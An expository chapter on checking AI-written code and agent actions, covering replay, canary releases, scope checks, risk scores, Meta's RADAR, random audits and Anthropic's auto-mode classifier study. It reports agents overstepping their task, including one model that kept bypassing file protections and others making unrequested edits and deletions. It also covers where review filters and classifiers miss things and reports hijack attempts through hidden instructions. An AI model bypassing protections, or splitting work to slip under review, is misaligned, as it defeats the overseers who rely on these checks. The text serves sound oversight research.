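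*FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta compares the old and new versions of its content recommendation systems before a change reaches users. The platform sets up both versions on matching machines and sends each recorded request to both, choosing at random which receives it first. Engineers can then compare speed, errors and resource use, or outputs such as the order in which each version ranks the same posts.

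Meta records only between one in 14,800 and one in 100,000 eligible requests, usually from the last one to four hours. At the lower rate, a type of request that arrives 100,000 times in that window appears in the recording about once on average and has a 37% chance of not appearing at all. A monthly batch of refunds would be missing on most days. Replay also doesn't preserve the order of a user's actions or how simultaneous requests interfere with one another, so it can miss faults that depend on either.

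Replay can do damage too, because the version under test may call services that real users depend on. At Meta, a proposed change once sent badly formed data to a shared prediction service, and the affected machines could not serve anyone until they restarted. Meta now sends some of these calls to separate copies of the services, limits others to a few machines, and stops a test when the services it calls show signs of trouble. Over 90 days, the separate copies of one service crashed more than 200,000 times, often because the same fault recurred, without directly affecting the machines that served users.

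*Mirroring* copies requests as they arrive instead of recording them. The old version answers the user, the new version receives the copy, and the system compares the two answers before discarding the new one. *Production-Driven Patch Generation* (2018) proposed this check for machine-written fixes long before coding agents existed. For a web server, the check compares the text of the pages that the two versions return.

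Mirroring is difficult for actions with lasting effects. If the shop mirrors a refund to a new version with access to the payment provider, the customer may get the money twice. *Production-Driven Patch Generation and Validation* (2016) avoids corrupting data by giving the copy read-only access to the database. This protects users, but it can't reveal faults in what the new version would have written.

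### Gradual release

Some faults appear only in real use. In a *canary release*, a team gives the new version to a small share of users, watches the results, and either extends the release or withdraws it. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives an example in which the new version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail.

Amazon Web Services (2021) described its release procedure in comments to NIST, the US standards agency. Each stage begins with a single machine or a similarly small unit, which handles at most 10% of the requests in its area. The system automatically restores the old version if errors, delays or other measurements cross a limit. A typical release waits at least an hour after the first machine and at least 12 hours after the first group of regions. It takes four or five business days to reach every region.

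In a canary release, unlike the other forms of comparison, the two versions receive different requests, so the team cannot compare outputs input by input. It has to compare overall rates, such as the share of requests that fail. This works for crashes and delays but can miss wrong answers. When the shop's new program refunds $108 instead of $120, it reports success and triggers no error alarm.

Rare inputs are also a problem. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 requests an hour and sends 5% of them to the new version, and one in every 1,000 requests is for a refund of $100 or more. The new version then handles about one such refund every two hours. If the shop waits an hour before extending the release, there is a 61% chance that the new version has not handled any. Some teams at Amazon Web Services therefore wait for a minimum number of requests of a particular kind, as well as a set time.

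A major Google outage in June 2025 shows that a careful release can fail to run the faulty code. According to Google's report, quoted by Willison (2025), a new feature went out region by region from 29 May, but the code that later failed never ran during the release because it needed a policy change to trigger it. That change came on 12 June. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) compares this to laying land mines across regions. Waiting longer between regions would have helped only if someone had made the policy change in the first region.

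Automatic withdrawal limits further harm but does not undo what has happened. Restoring the old program does not pay back the missing $12, and the old program may be unable to read data that the new one has stored. Amazon Web Services tests for this data problem before release. It also requires a team member to review every change before the automated process begins, so its experience supports gradual release only as an addition to reading.

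There is little evidence on how much harm the practice prevents. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that Waze, the navigation company, estimates it can prevent a quarter of the company's incidents. That would be worthwhile, but it would leave most incidents to other checks. Dauginis and Chen recommend the practice in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* as protection against bad AI-written code. They say that CloudKitchens uses it for over 80% of its service releases, but that figure doesn't show how many faults it catches.

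### Hard cases for comparison

Comparison treats the old version as correct outside *I*, which it sometimes isn't. Suppose the shop has never meant to discount gift cards, but the old program always has. If the new one does too, the comparison won't reveal the error. Google's automated system for judging canary releases has the same limit by design. According to *canary analysis* (2018), the system tests whether the new version is "meaningfully worse" than the old, not whether it is healthy in absolute terms. Regulators who clear a medical device by comparing it with an approved one also rely on the earlier product being sound. If the agent instead corrects the gift card prices without being asked, the difference appears outside *I*. The reviewer should still look at it, because another program may depend on the old prices.

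New features have no earlier behaviour to compare. The definition in DiffTestGen counts any working call to a new function as a difference, because the old version raises an error. Such a difference shows only that the function is new. ORION generally ignores these tests unless they also expose a failure in older behaviour. Comparison can still show that adding a gift-wrapping option did not change ordinary orders, but checking the gift wrapping itself requires tests with independently chosen answers.

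Some programs give different outputs each time they run because they use random numbers or print the time. Hu and colleagues remove incidental details such as timestamps, run each test again, and discard it if either version's result changes. This avoids false alarms, but it would also discard evidence that the new version had become unreliable. Wang and colleagues ran each test 20 times on both fixes and kept it if one fix always passed and the other failed at least once, which preserves evidence of occasional failures. Where possible, a team can prevent the variation by giving both versions the same clock and the same starting point for their random numbers.

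A comparison can also miss harm that appears only after it ends. A program that wastes a little memory on every request may run well for days, and a mistake in a yearly statement may not appear until December. A team can test the statement early by setting the clock forward on both versions. Like tests, comparison cannot show that code is hard to maintain.

Finally, there may be too many differences to read. If the shop raises its discount from 10% to 12%, the price of every order above $100 will change. The reviewer can write the intended change as a rule: the new price of these orders should be 88% of the full amount, and every other output should stay the same. The tool then lists only the outputs that break the rule. This also checks the new outputs on *I*, provided that the rule came from the shop and not from the new code. Developers can also split the work into one change that reorganises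 the code and another that alters its behaviour. For the reorganisation, *I* is empty and any difference is suspect, which makes it the easiest kind of change to check by comparison.

### Proving that two versions agree

Knowing that *D* lies within *I* would be better than checking only a sample. But no program can decide this for every pair of programs, even in the simplest case, where *I* is empty and the two versions should agree on all inputs.

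No tool can always decide whether two versions of a program behave the same, because it could then also solve the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. To see the connection, suppose the old version returns zero, and the new version first runs some program *P*, which needs no input, and then returns zero. The two versions agree on every input if *P* finishes, but disagree if *P* runs forever, because the new version then never returns. A tool that could always decide whether two versions agree could therefore decide whether any *P* finishes.

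This result rules out a tool that works for all programs, but many particular pairs are easy to compare. If the shop handles only whole cents between −$10,000 and $10,000, there are about two million possible amounts, and a computer can try them all in seconds, giving a complete proof for those amounts. Trying every input soon becomes impractical as inputs grow. A single 64-bit number, a standard size on modern computers, has about 18 billion billion possible values, which would take nearly 600 years to try at a billion a second.

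A *solver*, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, can often avoid trying them one by one. The shop's two versions differ only where an amount passes one discount test and fails the other. The old test requires the amount to exceed 100, and the new one requires it to be at least 100 after dropping any minus sign. Every amount that passes the old test also passes the new one, but exactly 100 and all amounts of −100 or below pass only the new one, so those amounts make up *D*. The team can then use the solver to search for a difference anywhere except at 100. It will return a refund, such as −100. Once the agent removes `abs`, the solver will find that no such difference exists, which proves the first condition for every amount.

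These proofs are practical for short functions with simple arithmetic and few loops, especially if the two versions have a similar structure. Chip designers routinely prove that a simplified circuit computes the same results as the original. Equivalence is much harder to prove when a loop can repeat any number of times, or when the program depends on a database or another company's service. A team can still prove it for the functions that calculate prices and use replayed requests for the rest.

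A proof also covers only what the team counts as output. Two versions can return the same price for every order while one takes a thousand times as long or writes customers' card numbers to a log.

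## Scope checks and sorting changes by risk

A *scope check* checks only whether a change touches something outside its task. Suppose a shop asks an AI to speed up its price calculation, and the AI's change leaves every price the same but starts writing customers' card numbers to a log. A scope check can catch this without comparing any outputs, because any edit to the logging code is outside the task.

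### Files, powers and the affected set

The list of files a change edits is the easiest part of its scope to check, and a machine can read it from the diff. If the library asks an agent to repair its fines program, a change that also edits the membership program needs an explanation.

A list of changed files doesn't show what those files control, so a scope check should also cover what the change can affect. One new line in a list of dependencies can bring in thousands of lines of other people's code that never appear in the diff. New permissions can let a program read data it couldn't before. An edit to a public interface, the functions that other programs call, can break software the team doesn't own. An edit to the tests, or to the automated pipeline that runs them, can alter the evidence the reviewer relies on.

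Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, examined agents' merged pull requests from June and July 2025. About 4.5% changed both the application and the files that build, test or deploy it, and most of these edited the automated pipeline. The study compared two samples of these pull requests with similar application-only ones. In the two samples, 43% and 56% merged without a comment or review from another person. Review was more common than for application-only changes in the larger sample (53.1% against 47.5%) and apparently less common in the smaller one (36.2% against 52.5%). These figures are over a year old. They suggest that people don't reliably look harder at changes to sensitive files, but an automated check can at least flag such changes every time.

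The *affected set* is everything whose behaviour a change can alter, including parts it does not edit. Suppose the library wants to shorten DVD loans from 21 days to seven. Its programs share a settings file, and an agent edits one line there:

```
- DEFAULT_LOAN_DAYS = 21
+ DEFAULT_LOAN_DAYS = 7
```

The DVD program uses this default, but so do others:

| Part of the system | Where its loan period comes from | Effect of the change |
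|---|---|---|
| DVD loans | The default | Seven days, as the library asked |
| Book loans | The default | Falls from 21 days to seven |
| Loans from other libraries | Its own setting of 60 days | None |
| Fines | The due date of each loan | Book fines start two weeks early |
| Reminder letters | Due dates stored in the database | Book reminders go out two weeks early |

A book returned after 20 days used to be on time. It now counts as 13 days late, and the fine is $2.60. The library's tests of the fines program still pass because they set the number of days late directly.

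Uber's *Controlling the Rollout of Large-Scale Monorepo Changes* reports that, of 500,000 changes to code shared by many of the company's services, 1.4% affected more than 100 services and 0.3% affected more than 1,000. Uber does not consider these changes riskier in themselves, but a fault in one does far more damage. The company therefore releases them to its least important services first, and to more important ones only after enough of the earlier releases have succeeded.

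Many tools predict the affected set using a *call graph*, a map of which functions call which others. They follow it from the edited function to everything that depends on it. *Managing Object-Oriented Integration and Regression Testing* calls such an analysis *safe* if it includes every affected part, and *precise* if it includes no unaffected ones. An analysis that always listed the whole program would be safe but useless. In the paper's example, analysis by class (a group of related functions) selected all five classes for retesting, while analysis by function selected only the changed function and one other.

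A gap in the map can make an analysis unsafe. *A Learning Algorithm for Change Impact Prediction* (2015) gives an example in which a missing connection causes the analysis to overlook an affected test. At the library, the reminder program takes due dates from the database and never calls the code that set them, so a call graph might not connect it with the loan setting. An incomplete affected set still helps a team decide where to compare old and new behaviour. Here, comparing the receipts for a single book loan would have exposed the mistake.

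### Writing the scope down

A machine can check scope only if someone writes it down in a form the machine can read. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* documents one way to do this for agents that submit pull requests. The team lists the files an agent may change, and the system refuses any change that touches another file. A separate list protects sensitive files by default, including dependency lists, automated workflows, the file that assigns reviewers, and the instructions that agents read. The system blocks any change that touches these files or, if the team prefers, hands it to a person. It also limits each change to 100 files and 1,024 kilobytes by default.

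A separate job applies the agent's changes after the agent finishes, so this check runs outside the agent's control. But the default list of protected files does not include ordinary tests. A team that wants to prevent an agent from changing its tests has to leave them off the list of files the agent may change.

Similar rules can apply to people as well as agents. GitHub's *About rulesets* describes rules that reject any upload to a private project if it changes named files or folders. Since August 2026, a team can ban a type of file everywhere except in particular places, according to GitHub's *Push rules in rulesets now support path exceptions* (2026). This is better than dropping a rule because one folder needs an exception, but someone should review the exceptions too.

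Teams can also tell the agent what it may touch, which helps, though instructions don't work on every model. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code the same harmless tasks with and without an explicit statement of scope. It overstepped in 17.1% of the tasks without the statement and in none of the tasks with it. In Lim and Neo's *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a written ban on bypassing file protections stopped two models completely, but a third, Kimi K3, kept bypassing them.

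A list of permitted files also does not show which edits the task requires. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (Eun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a fuller description that sorts files into four roles: those the agent may edit, those it may only read, those the task requires, and those it must leave alone. An AI system wrote each task's description from stored knowledge about the project. The agent then attempted 40 tasks from a company's code, once with the description and once without.

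| | Without the description | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary edits | 56 | 22 |
| Expected edits missing | 62 | 34 |
| Fully acceptable changes | 9 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

This is a sizeable gain from a small pilot, but more than half of the changes were still unacceptable. Some failed because the description was too narrow. The description was only advice in the pilot. If the system had enforced it, a mistake in the description could have blocked a correct change, so an enforced scope needs a way for the agent to request a wider one.

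A scope check also needs a reasonable definition of an unnecessary edit. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) does not count a new helper function as an extra edit if the function the agent was asked to write calls it. Without an allowance like this, the check would stop many good changes.

### Wrong changes inside the permitted area

A scope check does not show whether an edit to a permitted file is correct. A check that allowed edits to the settings file would pass both the library's change to its loan setting and a change that set the default to 700 days.

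Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, show how much unrequested editing a list of changed files can miss. They compared projects before and after agents worked on them, looking for files that an agent had edited, created or deleted without being asked, and for unrequested edits within the files it was meant to change. When OpenHands running GPT-5 had to write missing functions, it edited an unrelated file in only 0.5% of tasks, but in 59.3% it changed the function's written description, which it should have left alone. On tasks that involved deleting files or moving code between them, the same agent made unrequested deletions in 16.5% of runs, which a list of changed files would have revealed. The model is old, so these rates are poor guides to current agents, but a list of changed files still can't reveal unrequested edits within a file the agent was meant to change.

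Comparing a file's contents can catch an altered description, but not a violation of an unwritten rule, such as the library's August waiver for schoolchildren. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) recommends storing each such mistake an expert finds, along with the rule it broke, so that the project can reject the same mistake next time. This is sensible, but it doesn't help anyone find the mistake the first time.

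### Choosing which changes to read

Scope checks let some harmful changes through, so a team that can't read everything has to choose what to read. Reviewers already do this informally. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, for instance, respondents were much more willing to accept AI-written documentation updates than AI-written performance changes.

One rule is to read only changes above a certain size. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) suggests that teams consider thresholds based on the number of files or lines. These are easy to apply, but the library's one-line change to its loan setting would always fall below them.

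A *risk score* uses more information. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta used past changes to predict which new ones would cause a severe fault for users. The version then in use was a statistical model with about a dozen types of input, including how many files a change edited, whether those files had been involved in earlier faults, whether they belonged to a critical service, and how many changes the author had merged before. It replaced a hand-maintained list of risky folders, which treated an edit to a comment as being as risky as an edit to the code beside it.

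Abreu and colleagues tested several models on 181,052 changes, 305 of which had caused a severe fault. The 10% of changes that a statistical model rated riskiest included 27.9% of the harmful ones, and the 10% that a language model trained on past changes rated riskiest included 42.3%. A random 10% would include 10% of the harmful changes on average.

In a more recent illustration, Adams and colleagues describe the score as flagging 10% of changes to catch 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose a team has 1,000 changes, of which 10 are harmful, and can read 100 of them:

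| How the team picks the 100 | Harmful changes read | Harmful changes unread | Harmful share of the unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 9 | 1.0% |
| Meta's 2024 statistical model | 2.8 | 7.2 | 0.8% |
| Best language model in the 2024 test | 4.2 | 5.8 | 0.6% |
| The 60% illustration | 6 | 4 | 0.4% |

With the 60% score, the team catches six harmful changes at best, and four remain among the 900 that nobody reads. It will probably catch fewer, because readers miss things. If they recognise 70% of the harmful changes they read, they stop 4.2 on average and let 5.8 through.

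The earlier formula for the value of a passing test also applies to a low score. A low score multiplies the odds that a change is harmful by about 0.44, compared with 0.21 for a pass on the honest author's tests, so it is weaker evidence than those tests but a useful addition to them. The best model in the 2024 test put 88.5% of harmful changes in the riskier half. Reading that half would leave about one of the ten harmful changes unread, but the team would have to read 500 changes instead of 100.

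As with tests, the result also depends on how common harmful changes are. Only 0.17% of the changes in Meta's test data were harmful, so someone reading the riskiest 10% would come across one harmful change in about 140. Staying alert for something that rare is difficult. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that about 5% of changes at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, led to recorded incidents. At that rate, 1,000 changes would include 50 harmful ones, and a score that caught 60% of them would still leave 20 unread. A team therefore needs to know its own rate before deciding how much it can leave unread. The two companies' rates don't show which one writes better code, because the companies define harm differently.

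### Meta's automated reviewer

Meta uses its risk score as one part of RADAR, the system it built to approve low-risk changes as the amount of code grew beyond what its reviewers could handle. Adams and colleagues describe RADAR as a series of filters, and a change that fails any of them goes to a person.

RADAR first classifies each change by its source, which determines the filters it must pass:

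| Source of the change | Usual risk-score limit | AI reviewer reads each change? | Other main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed transformation, such as renaming a function everywhere | None | No | People have approved the transformation itself |
| A bulk edit written by AI | Safest 20% | Yes | People have approved the setup |
| A type of chore given to RACER, Meta's coding agent | Safest 50% if on an approved list, otherwise 20% | Yes | A clean record for that type of chore |
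| A person | Safest 5% | Yes | The author has a suitable role and experience |

Each part of Meta can set its own limits. One has effectively switched off the risk score for automated changes and relies on the AI reviewer instead.

The system then excludes some code, including open-source code, code that falls under US financial-reporting law, and code that requires extra reviews. It also excludes RACER chores with "test" in their name, a crude rule that keeps the agent from changing test infrastructure without a person's involvement. Other checks depend on evidence from that infrastructure.

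The AI reviewer reads the code and sorts the edits into categories. The categories it considers safe include removing unused code, adding tests and reorganising code without changing its behaviour. It approves a change only if every edit is in a safe category and its confidence is at least eight out of ten. A change goes to a person if it contains a suspected bug, a security problem or substantial restructuring. Deterministic checks, which apply fixed rules without AI judgement, cover things such as test results and forbidden files or phrases.

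For RACER, a type of chore must also have caused no incidents in the past 60 days, had few changes reversed or rejected by people, and merged enough changes for that record to be meaningful. Each type of chore has a daily cap on the number of changes it can produce, ranging from 10 to 2,000. Approved automated changes wait for a set time before merging so that anyone who objects can stop them, but this delay is a safeguard only if someone is looking at the queue.

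If a person's change passes the main filters, its author can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it later. If it also meets stricter conditions, nobody has to review it.

By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%. Its changes were reversed at one third the rate of other changes at Meta and caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate.

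### What the ratios leave open

These ratios do not show that automated review is safer than human review, because Meta chose low-risk changes for RADAR, and those should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them.

Meta's 2024 data give a rough idea of how much selection alone can reduce severe faults. The half of those changes that the best model ranked as safer contained 11.5% of the harmful ones, or about one eighth as many as the riskier half, even though both halves had gone through Meta's ordinary process, which included human review. RADAR adds many other filters to the score, so selection could plausibly account for most of the difference in incidents, and perhaps all of it.

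The ratios also cover all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including some 200,000 that it did not merge itself. If every incident came from a change that it did merge, the incident rate for those changes would be about 1.6 times as high as the published ratio implies, but still only about one thirtieth of the rate for other changes.

The study was observational, as Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, and it kept altering the rules as the system expanded. For example, it raised the risk-score limit to include the safest half of changes rather than the safest quarter. Adams and colleagues saw no loss of safety after the limit rose, but they acknowledge that other rules and the mix of changes may have shifted at the same time. They add that it can be hard to tell which change caused an incident when several merge close together.

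According to a note in the paper, experts examined the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. That is reassuring, but the experts worked at the company that built the system and made the judgement in hindsight.

A randomised trial would be more convincing. Meta could take the changes that RADAR is ready to approve, send a random half to human reviewers, and compare incidents in the two halves. Because incidents are so rare, the trial would need a great many changes, but Meta has enough, since RADAR's daily volume has reached 25,000.

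Meta found a large group of changes it could merge without human review while incidents in that group stayed rare. This is valuable for a company with a long queue of changes waiting for review, even if human reviewers would have done just as well.

### Outdated risk scores

Risk scores come from models trained on past changes, so they can become less accurate when different people or tools write the code, or when coding habits shift. Abreu and colleagues trained their models on changes from January 2022 to May 2023, before coding agents wrote much of anyone's code. They warned that the models' performance might decline and that regular retraining might be needed.

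Some inputs may also mean something different for an agent. The number of changes an author has merged is a reasonable sign of a person's experience. But an agent that merges thousands of changes a week would soon look more experienced than any engineer, and it would keep that total after its maker replaced the underlying model. RADAR's 60-day record has a similar weakness, since the old model's clean record could carry over to the new one. A team could restart the record whenever the model changes, but people would then have to review more changes for a while.

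*ReDef* (2025) notes that it is unclear whether defect-prediction models understand code changes or rely on superficial patterns in the text. If they rely on patterns, a new agent with a tidier style could get lower risk scores without writing safer code.

Teams can retrain their risk scores, and open-source tools such as *DRS-OSS* (2025) support this. But retraining requires examples of harmful changes by the new agent, which teams get only after those changes have caused harm.

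If the risk score gets worse at catching harmful changes, reviewers will find fewer problems and may conclude that the agent has improved. Suppose 10 of 1,000 changes are harmful, and people read the 100 that the score ranks as riskiest. If the share of harmful changes that the score catches falls from 60% to 30%, the 100 changes people read will contain three harmful ones instead of six, and the 900 unread changes will contain seven instead of four.

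### Small changes that are harmful together

Risk scores and most other checks assess one change at a time, but changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose the library's website checks that a borrower's membership is current when they reserve a book, and the program at the front desk checks again when they collect it. One agent removes the website's check as a duplicate, and on the same day another agent removes the front desk's check for the same reason. The library has a test that fails if someone can reserve and collect a book with an expired card. It passes for each change because each agent worked on a copy that still had the other check. Once both changes merge, people with expired cards can borrow books.

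The team can catch this by running the tests again on the combined version before merging the second change. That doesn't help when the harm builds up gradually. If 50 changes each make the library's website 1% slower, every one of them may pass a check that allows a 2% slowdown, but together they make the site about 64% slower. Regulators who certify only what has changed on an aircraft face a similar problem.

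Limits on size and risk can make this worse by giving agents a reason to divide their work. Ten small changes may each score low enough to avoid human review, even though the same work in a single change would not. RADAR's daily caps limit how many changes from one type of chore can be merged before people notice a problem, but they do not test how changes from different sources combine. To check that, a team has to compare the current program with an older version, such as the one running a month earlier.

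### Random audits

If nobody ever examines the changes that merged without human review, a team learns about their faults only when something goes wrong. In a *random audit*, people thoroughly examine a random sample of these changes.

Audits are an inefficient way to catch harmful changes. In the earlier example, four harmful changes remained among 900 unread ones. If the team audits 90 of the 900, each harmful change has a one-in-ten chance of being in the sample. The audit will find 0.4 of them on average, and there is a 66% chance it will find none.

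Random audits are mainly useful for measuring the share of unread changes that are harmful. If a random sample of *n* changes contains no harmful ones, the team can be about 95% confident that the harmful share of all unread changes is below 3/*n*. For a clean sample of 300, that limit is about 1%. Showing that the share is below 0.44%, the level in the example, would take about 675 clean results, so a small team would have to combine results from many months. A company that merges 15,000 unread changes a day could audit 1% of them and have 4,500 results after 30 days. If all were clean, the harmful share would probably be below 0.07%.

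These limits assume that the auditors recognise every harmful change they examine. If they recognise only half, the limits double. Auditors should therefore do more than an ordinary reviewer would, such as running held-out tests and comparing the old and new behaviour across the affected set. If Meta's experts were right that human reviewers would have missed the incidents RADAR let through, auditors who only read the changes quickly would miss similar faults.

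The team should draw the sample after the agents finish their work, so that the agents cannot know which changes people will examine. It can audit more changes from a new model than from an established one, as long as it allows for this when estimating the overall share. The results can also help retrain the risk score, because they include changes that the old score rated as safe.

Some audits should treat a group of changes as a single change. For the library, an auditor could run the program as it was before a week's changes and as it was after them, and in each version try to borrow a reserved book with an expired card.

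## Approving the actions of agents

If an audit finds a bad code change weeks after it merged, the team can restore the old code. But agents also run commands on live systems, pay invoices, send messages and delete records, and restoring old code doesn't undo those actions. A person who approves such an action usually has to decide before it happens, and has less information than a code reviewer.

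### How an action differs from a change

A team can test a code change before merging it, but an agent's action takes effect when the agent performs it, and some effects are permanent. If a library's agent emails 3,000 borrowers about fines they do not owe, the library can apologise but cannot take the emails back.

Actions also often lack a before-and-after view. A diff lists every line that would change, but a command to delete all files older than 30 days does not list the files it would delete. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files, including 31 in which the approval prompt gave the user too little information. These prompts showed commands but not their effects on the files. One was a request to run a routine-looking script called setup.py, and approving it allowed whatever code the script contained.

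Agents also request approval in the middle of a task, when the user wants them to continue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the same person has to both pursue their own goal and judge whether each step is accurate, safe and appropriate.

Approvers may also see too little of the task to judge a step. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. Suppose a library lets its agent read borrowers' records and post notices on its website. Both are ordinary actions, but an agent that reads the list of overdue borrowers and then posts it has published private information. Someone who approves only the post may not know where the names came from.

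### Units of approval

A person can approve an agent's work in four different units:

| Unit | What the person decides | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A single action | Whether the agent may run this command or send this message | How it combines with other actions |
| A plan | Whether the proposed steps are a sensible way to do the task | Departures from the plan |
| A bounded set of permissions | What the agent may do without asking | Harmful uses of a permitted action |
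| A finished result | Whether to accept what the agent produced | Lasting harm done along the way |

Users can easily confuse approving one command with approving a set of permissions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that two coding agents, Copilot CLI and Codex, offer both one-off approvals and approvals that last for a session or longer. A user who picks the longer option when prompted about one command has approved a set of permissions.

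When a user refuses a single action, the agent usually looks for another way to finish the task. This is helpful if the user objected only to the method, such as opening a file with personal data. If the user objected to the aim, they need to say so, because the agent may otherwise keep pursuing it.

A person can also change an action before approving it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon product, Bedrock Agents, that can return an action to a person to edit its details before it runs. For example, a librarian could correct the wording of an email instead of refusing it and hoping for a better one.

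Approving only the finished result suits work confined to an environment the team can discard. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests by morning. If all three are bad, the engineer can discard them. If the agent had spent the night paying invoices, rejecting its work in the morning would not undo the payments.

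### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue*, the loss of attention that comes from answering many prompts, is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research from 2010 and 2012 in which few people read or understood the permissions an app requested at installation, and people accepted consent forms that looked like familiar boilerplate.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. It compares a system that sends a person five actions a day for approval with one that sends five hundred. The second may include more of the dangerous actions, but by the three-hundredth prompt the person is likely to be clicking "approve" out of habit. Sending more actions for approval can therefore reduce the number of dangerous ones that people stop.

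Many users turn off permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, start in a mode that skips permission checks. 62% of users have either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. In 80 of the 290 reports of mishandled files, users had let actions through automatically.

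Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure doesn't by itself show carelessness, because if one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust, so a tool that gives an agent wider permissions after many approvals might be rewarding it for tiring out its user.

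### Anthropic's permission study

In August 2026, Anthropic made *auto mode* the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans, and in October it began extending the mode to most of its other apps. Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a *classifier*, an AI model that judges whether an action is safe enough to run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

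To compare this with human approval, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, to do a coding task in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

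The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published counts are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers as a second check after auto mode would have stopped six more commands, raising the total from 937 to 943. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 13.6% overall, so the two checks tended to miss the same commands.

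Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may explain much of the testers' decline, but those who clicked quickly without reading would also reach 50 prompts sooner, so differences between testers could account for part of it. The early figure is more worrying, since testers were already missing about five out of six dangerous commands, so sending people fewer prompts may not be enough.

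Anthropic also found that, in real use, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed but only 3% of individual permission requests. Among sessions from May and June that an automated safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least seven on a ten-point scale, where zero is easily undone harm, such as overwriting a scratch file, and seven is damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

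### Limits of the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code, chose the comparison, and benefits if customers let agents run longer. It reports that team and enterprise customers using auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic's commercial interest does not make the results wrong, but an independent replication would be useful.

The testers had less reason to be careful than ordinary users, since they were not working on their own code and would not have to clean up any damage, though being watched may have made them more careful. It is hard to say which effect was larger. But to match auto mode, ordinary users would have to catch about six and a half times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, and low stakes alone seem unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

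The test may also have been easy for the classifier, because the substituted commands were clearly dangerous. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, that version missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Some of the 52 actions were collected because an employee had refused them, so attentive people do catch things that an automated check can miss.

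Auto mode raises few false alarms. The earlier version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions. If the newer version is similar, its approval multiplies the odds that an action is dangerous by about 0.11, using the same formula as for a passing test. A tester's approval multiplies those odds by 0.86 at best, so it is almost worthless as evidence.

The figures from flagged sessions are much weaker evidence. Flagged sessions are not a random sample, and the system may flag the two modes differently. Suppose that each mode has the same number of sessions and that 63 sessions in each contain serious harm. If the system flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes are equally safe. In addition, an AI model graded the sessions, and Anthropic does not report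 checking its grades against human grades.

Some users also choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more chances to cause serious harm than auto mode sessions.

The plan figures also have more than one possible explanation. A user may reject a plan because it is too long, solves the wrong problem or uses a design they dislike. So the 39% shows that people engage with plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in one. Testing that would require putting dangerous steps into plans, as the study did with commands.

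Two outside tests don't settle how the classifier compares with human reviewers, because neither included any. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran synthetic attacks against the classifier, and Anthropic's changes in response cut its miss rate from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's agents with instructions hidden in material the agents read, and none succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so nearly all of that protection came from the models themselves.

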